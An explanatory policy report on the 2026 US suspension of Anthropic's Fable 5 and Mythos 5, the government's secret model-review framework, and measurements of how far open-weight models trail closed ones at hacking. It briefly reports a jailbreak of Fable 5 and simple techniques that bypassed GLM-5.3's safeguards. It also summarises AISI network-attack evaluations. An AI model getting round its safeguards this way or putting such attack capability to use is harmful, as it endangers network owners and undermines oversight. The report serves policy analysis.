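At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic cut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

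The department used export controls, which are separate from the new order. US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export ban can bar a company from sharing the technology with its own foreign engineers. The government could therefore stop a release even though the order disclaimed any licensing power.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The Stimson Center reports that Amazon had alerted senior White House officials, and Cyber Security News (2026) adds that NSA reviewers were also concerned. According to Anthropic, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without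 a jailbreak.

The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders must rely mainly on Anthropic's account. Anthropic's broader objection is easier to assess. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. But Anthropic had considered a model this capable safe to sell largely because of its filters, so officials had some reason to react quickly to a report that someone had bypassed them.

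The ban also took Mythos 5 from defenders, and more than 100 security researchers objected publicly. Ten days earlier, Trump had told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, which Axios quotes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions qualified, though it was unclear which. Everyone else had to wait until the controls ended on 30 June.

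It is hard to tell what made the models acceptable again. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. Cyber Security News reports that he also relied on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report them, and work with the government on releases. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A promise to report security risks is an ordinary safety condition, but "alignment" with a country's interests is very vague.

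### A launch for about twenty customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned to open the model to everyone but started with about 20 partners, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a stronger government role to staff, saying officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.

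OpenAI didn't think Sol had reached "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking in its safety policy. In tests on two browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't put together a complete one by itself. OpenAI also gave the limits of such tests as a reason for a phased release, so the government's request wasn't its only reason for caution.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It complied because it expected that to be the best route to a wide launch within weeks. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given its approval. OpenAI had a financial reason to object, since it loses sales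 when a launch is late, but its point about defenders is reasonable. The twelve-day delay protected few people outside the chosen group, because repairs typically take far longer to reach users, but it also did the public little harm.

Officials acted in both cases before they finished designing the framework. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that nobody had done the preparation or hired the necessary experts, and called the resulting approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

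### Gold Eagle and the trusted partners

Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse the order called for. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it with companies that choose to take part, to coordinate how people find, confirm and repair flaws in critical infrastructure.

Days after the launch, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the government would have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, and that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of the approvals. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* covers both the report and a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. The order gives the clearinghouse no say over access to models, and elsewhere provides only for officials to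 "collaborate" with developers in choosing partners. If CNBC's sources were right, the government's role had grown well beyond what the order provides for.

Both descriptions could still be accurate. A developer tells officials about a coming model, lets them test it, agrees with them on a list of early users, and waits until they are content with a wider launch. It can legally refuse to do any of this, but it knows that the Commerce Department can impose export controls that take effect immediately.

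The order gives no criteria for trusted partners beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America".

The finished framework might have cleared this up, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided to show it only to selected companies. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Models under review stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from several parts of the administration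 take part. Companies were told they should submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, but by then a developer may have been using the model internally for months.

Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that the test itself might need to stay classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction seems right, because publishing the test questions could help a developer or an attacker get around them, whereas publishing the rules for choosing partners would mostly help applicants and critics. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the rules.

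The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unanswered questions about it, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no sign that the White House had published or abandoned it by early December, and there is little public evidence of how it worked in November and December.

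It is also unclear which later models went through the review. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing the model in phases on 3 September. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia NEWS (2026), Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical" for hacking, and the company opened its advanced functions in stages through Daybreak. OpenAI therefore had its own reason to go slowly, so the phased release doesn't show that officials asked for it. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company pulled a release over security worries at the end of September, probably delaying GPT-6.1. That could also have been OpenAI's own decision.

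### More time, but a single gatekeeper

Government review can reduce early misuse. Testers may find a dangerous ability that the developer missed, and a launch to 20 partners keeps a model from most criminals for a little longer. A waiting period that applied to everyone could also ease the race between developers, because a careful company would not fall behind rivals that had to wait as long. But if the review is voluntary, a rival can skip it and gain a month. The review can therefore ease the race only if developers are under pressure to take part, and critics of the system dislike that pressure.

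The framework also doesn't restrict Chinese open models. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Officials had considered other tools, such as making US companies that host Chinese open models liable for security breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

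The framework excludes open models, which is hard to justify on safety grounds. A check before release is most valuable for these models because nobody can withdraw published weights, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours. The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

Letting one government decide who gets access creates other dangers. If Anthropic wrongly refuses a customer, the customer can try OpenAI, but a mistaken official can shut them out of both. Officials can also use the power for political ends. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but he worried that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic, according to PBS. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines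 a president secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

The worry has a factual basis, because the Department of Defense had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. But Amazon's warning is a more innocent explanation for the June ban. OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the department, also faced a restriction two weeks later, although it received a request rather than a ban. The Center for American Progress itself says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

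The review is also relevant to the risk that a few people seize power, because the developer and the executive branch may be the only ones with access to the most capable model for up to a month. Davidson and his co-authors recommended sharing such capabilities with the legislature and independent auditors too. The framework's access logs would expose misuse of the model only if someone outside the chain of command could read them.

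The Stimson Center argues that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from resilience. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind, but expects open models to catch up within a year. Its best evidence is the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the cybersecurity agency to which the order assigns much of the defensive work. The proposal shows that resilience had too little support, but not that restricting models was the cause. Much of the order concerns defence, and Gold Eagle could speed up repairs if it has enough staff.

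### Depending on models that another country can switch off

The withdrawal in June did limited damage partly because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. If it had been withdrawn after a year, a hospital or tax office that relied on it would have lost it just as abruptly. Older Anthropic models still worked, but software built around one model may not run well on another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. If a developer could check nationality instantly, the next ban might apply only to foreigners.

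Foreign governments learned that Washington could cut off their citizens' access without warning or public explanation. The Stimson Center expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI in response. China may not be a dependable supplier of hosted models either, since it has drafted its own export controls. But nobody can switch off an open-weight model already running on a country's own computers. Restrictions meant to keep a capability from dangerous users could therefore push foreign users towards models that no developer monitors.

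### The case for making review mandatory

Some critics of the June ban want the government to have more formal authority. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* argues that the order provides a government test of when a model has become dangerous, which is the foundation a workable mandatory system would need, but rules out such a system. People often compare this kind of system to the Food and Drug Administration's, in which the agency must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it.

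Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit requirement without a plausible basis in statute. But two think tanks with different politics believe that such a requirement already exists in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto preapproval regime in June, and the Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in August.

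The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". California's SB 53 already requires disclosure from large developers but doesn't require them to get approval before a release.

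A law along these lines would address several of the faults seen in June. Officials would have to apply a published standard and give reasons, and a company could challenge their decisions without relying on their goodwill. The law would also treat every developer alike, which a voluntary scheme can't. But it wouldn't supply the experts whose absence Khan complained about, and a fixed standard could go out of date within months. Courts would also have to move fast, since the ban on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks.

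## How long a lead lasts: measurements from 2025 and 2026

Restricting access to a model keeps its capabilities from most people only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how long that takes, and their estimates range from about two months to ten. The estimates differ mostly because the groups measured the lag in different ways and tested different skills.

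### How to measure the open-weight lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method. It counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well on a general index to the release of the open-weight model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. No stronger open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. At release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

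The lag grows every day until the next open release, so the average lag over time is longer than the lag on release days. Suppose a new open model appears every four months and is two months behind when it arrives. The lag then grows from two months to six before dropping back to two, and averages four.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and measured the time since the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Scores on its index are uncertain, so it treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated recalculations. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's.

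Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on the best estimates Kimi was at least five months behind. But Kimi's margin of error ran from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of several closed models from February and March 2026.

All these figures show how long ago closed models first reached the level open models have now, but defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) placed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the first closed model at its level. Both scored 51 on the index used, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, and nobody could yet say when an open model would reach that score.

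### Public tests and private ones

Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points on its index, between January 2023 and October 2025. In 2026 the gap was 8 points. The increase is weak evidence that the closed developers' lead is growing, because the first figure averages almost three years and the second only five months. The public frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points takes nearly seven months, so the four-month figure may be too low.

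Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

Open models are much further behind closed models on benchmarks whose questions their developers can't see beforehand. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The gap is the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark and an open model doing the same. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

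Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason is that open developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. Part of the difference could also come from the testing. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. Some of the "private" questions have also been partly exposed. Even so, the lead on unfamiliar work is probably longer than the three or four months usually reported.

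Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era of AI, so one fixed set gives a misleading history. Open and closed models both approach full marks on old tests, so the measured gap disappears, while the models of 2023 all score near zero on new tests, which makes their order mostly noise. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture.

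Extending a trend from a single index is especially risky. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in the shrinking gap on one popular index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. The same post averaged 18 benchmarks and found a nearly flat lag of just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

### AISI's study of hacking ability

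General scores are little help in predicting when criminals will get a particular dangerous skill. Britain's AISI measured the lag for hacking directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws, breaking codes or working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Of these, 18 were suited to someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 to an apprentice, 19 to a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 to an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task.

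The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
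| Simulated network | As far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost of a full network run | About $46 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: about $85) | $1.19 |
| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. At advertised prices, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model on the network about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, though AISI used other hosting companies.

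AISI considered the network result weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it had few networks. When a model stopped partway, AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned against using the result to predict how soon open models would match the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

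The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Epoch AI's later figure looks less alarming. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which scored 160. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put that score between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which scored 162 and 165 in April. The best closed models had since reached 171.

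Much of the difference between Epoch's estimate and AISI's range comes from their different end dates. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch counted back from mid-October, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were due. Without those weeks, Epoch's estimate of the lag is roughly four and a half to five and a half months, well within AISI's range.

### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

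In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, a reasonable start date for the adaptation buffer because the model's existence was public from then on.

On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own servers and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together, and it completed the network in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). If one success is enough to count, the lag from Mythos Preview's announcement to the date Kimi's weights were due was 111 days, or about 3.6 months.

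On average, though, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The best two of those models finished the network in six and seven out of ten attempts. Measured by reliable ability, the American lead had not yet ended.

Reliability matters less when the attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds in 70% needs two. The extra attempts may cost only money on a neglected network, but on a well-defended one each failure gives the defenders another chance to notice the attack. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a low success rate precisely, so Kimi's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

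Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. In tests on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Last Ones was deliberately built with a path for attackers, which may explain how Kimi could finish it without this skill.

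GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.ai trained it specifically on security tasks and was worried enough by the result to delay releasing the weights by two weeks, to late August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that models similar to Mythos Preview had reached malicious actors. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and GLM-5.3 still scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index.

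On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on three new networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, so Moonshot's model lagged it by almost five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

The exposure formula from earlier, *E* = max(0, *R* − *B*), converts these dates into months of danger. The hospitals in the earlier example needed eight months to find, repair and install fixes, so *R* is 8. If they all began on 7 April, they would be exposed for the following periods:

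| What counts as catching up with Mythos Preview | Open-weight model and date of weights | Buffer (*B*) | Exposure (*E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing The Last Ones once | Kimi K3, 27 July (due date) | 3.6 months | 4.4 months |
| Building complete attacks, in Anthropic's judgement | GLM-5.3, late August | 4.7 months | 3.3 months |
| Equalling Mythos 5 on harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 6.9 months | 1.1 months |

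The last row assumes that Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview. Even so, seven months is quick. Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index, so one might have expected open models to need about seven months on top of their usual lag.

Few hospitals could have begun on 7 April, because most organisations had no access to a model of this kind until Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Fable 5's filters restricted security work. A hospital that started on 9 June would have had less than five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, and would then have been exposed for just over three months. The buffer can also end before the weights come out. Kimi K3 was available on Moonshot's servers eleven days before its weights were due, and its safeguards didn't stop AISI and CAISI from using it to attempt attacks.

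In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that AI can turn published fixes into working attacks before users receive the update. Repairing a flaw can therefore help attackers, so defenders have to speed up both repair and delivery.

An attacker with only a home computer may have to wait longer than the table suggests. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. But renting a larger machine isn't difficult, so the delay gives defenders extra time only against the least resourceful attackers. None of these figures applies to the vaccine example, since AISI tested only hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

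### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

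AISI's December test suggests that what remained was still dangerous. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a hacking test on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each success cost about $42.

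Removing the material probably achieved so little because hacking depends heavily on general programming and reasoning, as was already clear from Mythos Preview. If a developer deletes texts about hacking but makes its model better at programming, the model will likely regain much of the skill. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on the missing material. The removal helped somewhat, making the model fail about twice as often on that test, but developers would still need to control access.

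Z.ai relied on refusals and a short delay. It gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 two weeks early, a small version of Project Glasswing, but defenders need months. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. This result again comes from a competitor, though AISI had found that a few repeated attempts were enough to overcome DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals.

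Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, an open model with similar ability to GPT-6 Astra should appear between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

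### Should governments ban Chinese open models?

The length of the lead depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. On Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lead would have been nearly three months longer.

The US government can delay a release by Anthropic or OpenAI, but the delay achieves less if a Chinese developer soon publishes a similar model. This is the best argument for banning Chinese models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban between July and September 2026 and decided against it.

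A ban on Chinese models would bind American businesses and hosting companies, but a criminal abroad could still download the weights, and copies already in circulation would remain. The people most likely to obey include defenders, such as a hospital that wants to check its own network with a model that keeps its data private and that no supplier can withdraw.

Officials had considered liability rules for American hosting companies, and these are easier to defend. The largest open models need expensive hardware that many attackers would have to rent, and a host can check its customers and monitor use. Such rules would hinder casual attackers while leaving defenders free to run the models themselves. They would do little to stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group.

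China could lengthen the lag far more effectively by stopping its own companies from publishing weights, and it has drafted export controls. If Beijing applied them to the strongest open models, the rest of the world might have to wait for American or European ones. But Chinese companies and agencies could keep using the models, so capabilities would spread more slowly but also be more concentrated. The controls would also be a poor basis for American or European planning, because Beijing could lift them at any time.

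### The distance from unreleased models

Nearly all these measurements start from the date a closed model was released or announced. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI says that leading companies don't always release their best models. The measured lag therefore understates how far open models are behind the strongest models, including unreleased ones.

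The measured length of a lead depends on the starting date. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, and Anthropic's own staff presumably had it earlier still, so every buffer in the table above is shorter than the time between the capability first existing and reaching an open model. Brinton's estimate, described earlier, put Anthropic's best internal model about four months ahead of its best public one on an average day. If the best open model is another four months behind the public frontier, it is about eight months behind what Anthropic's engineers can use. That sum is rough because the two estimates come from different indexes and Brinton's covers a single company during an unusual period.

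The months a developer keeps a model secret lengthen its lead without giving defenders more time to prepare. If a company keeps a model secret for four months and an open equivalent appears four months after its release, the company has had the capability to itself for much of eight months, while a hospital has had only four to prepare. If the company told defenders about the capability at the start, without releasing the model, they would have all eight months, provided the news didn't help rivals catch up sooner.
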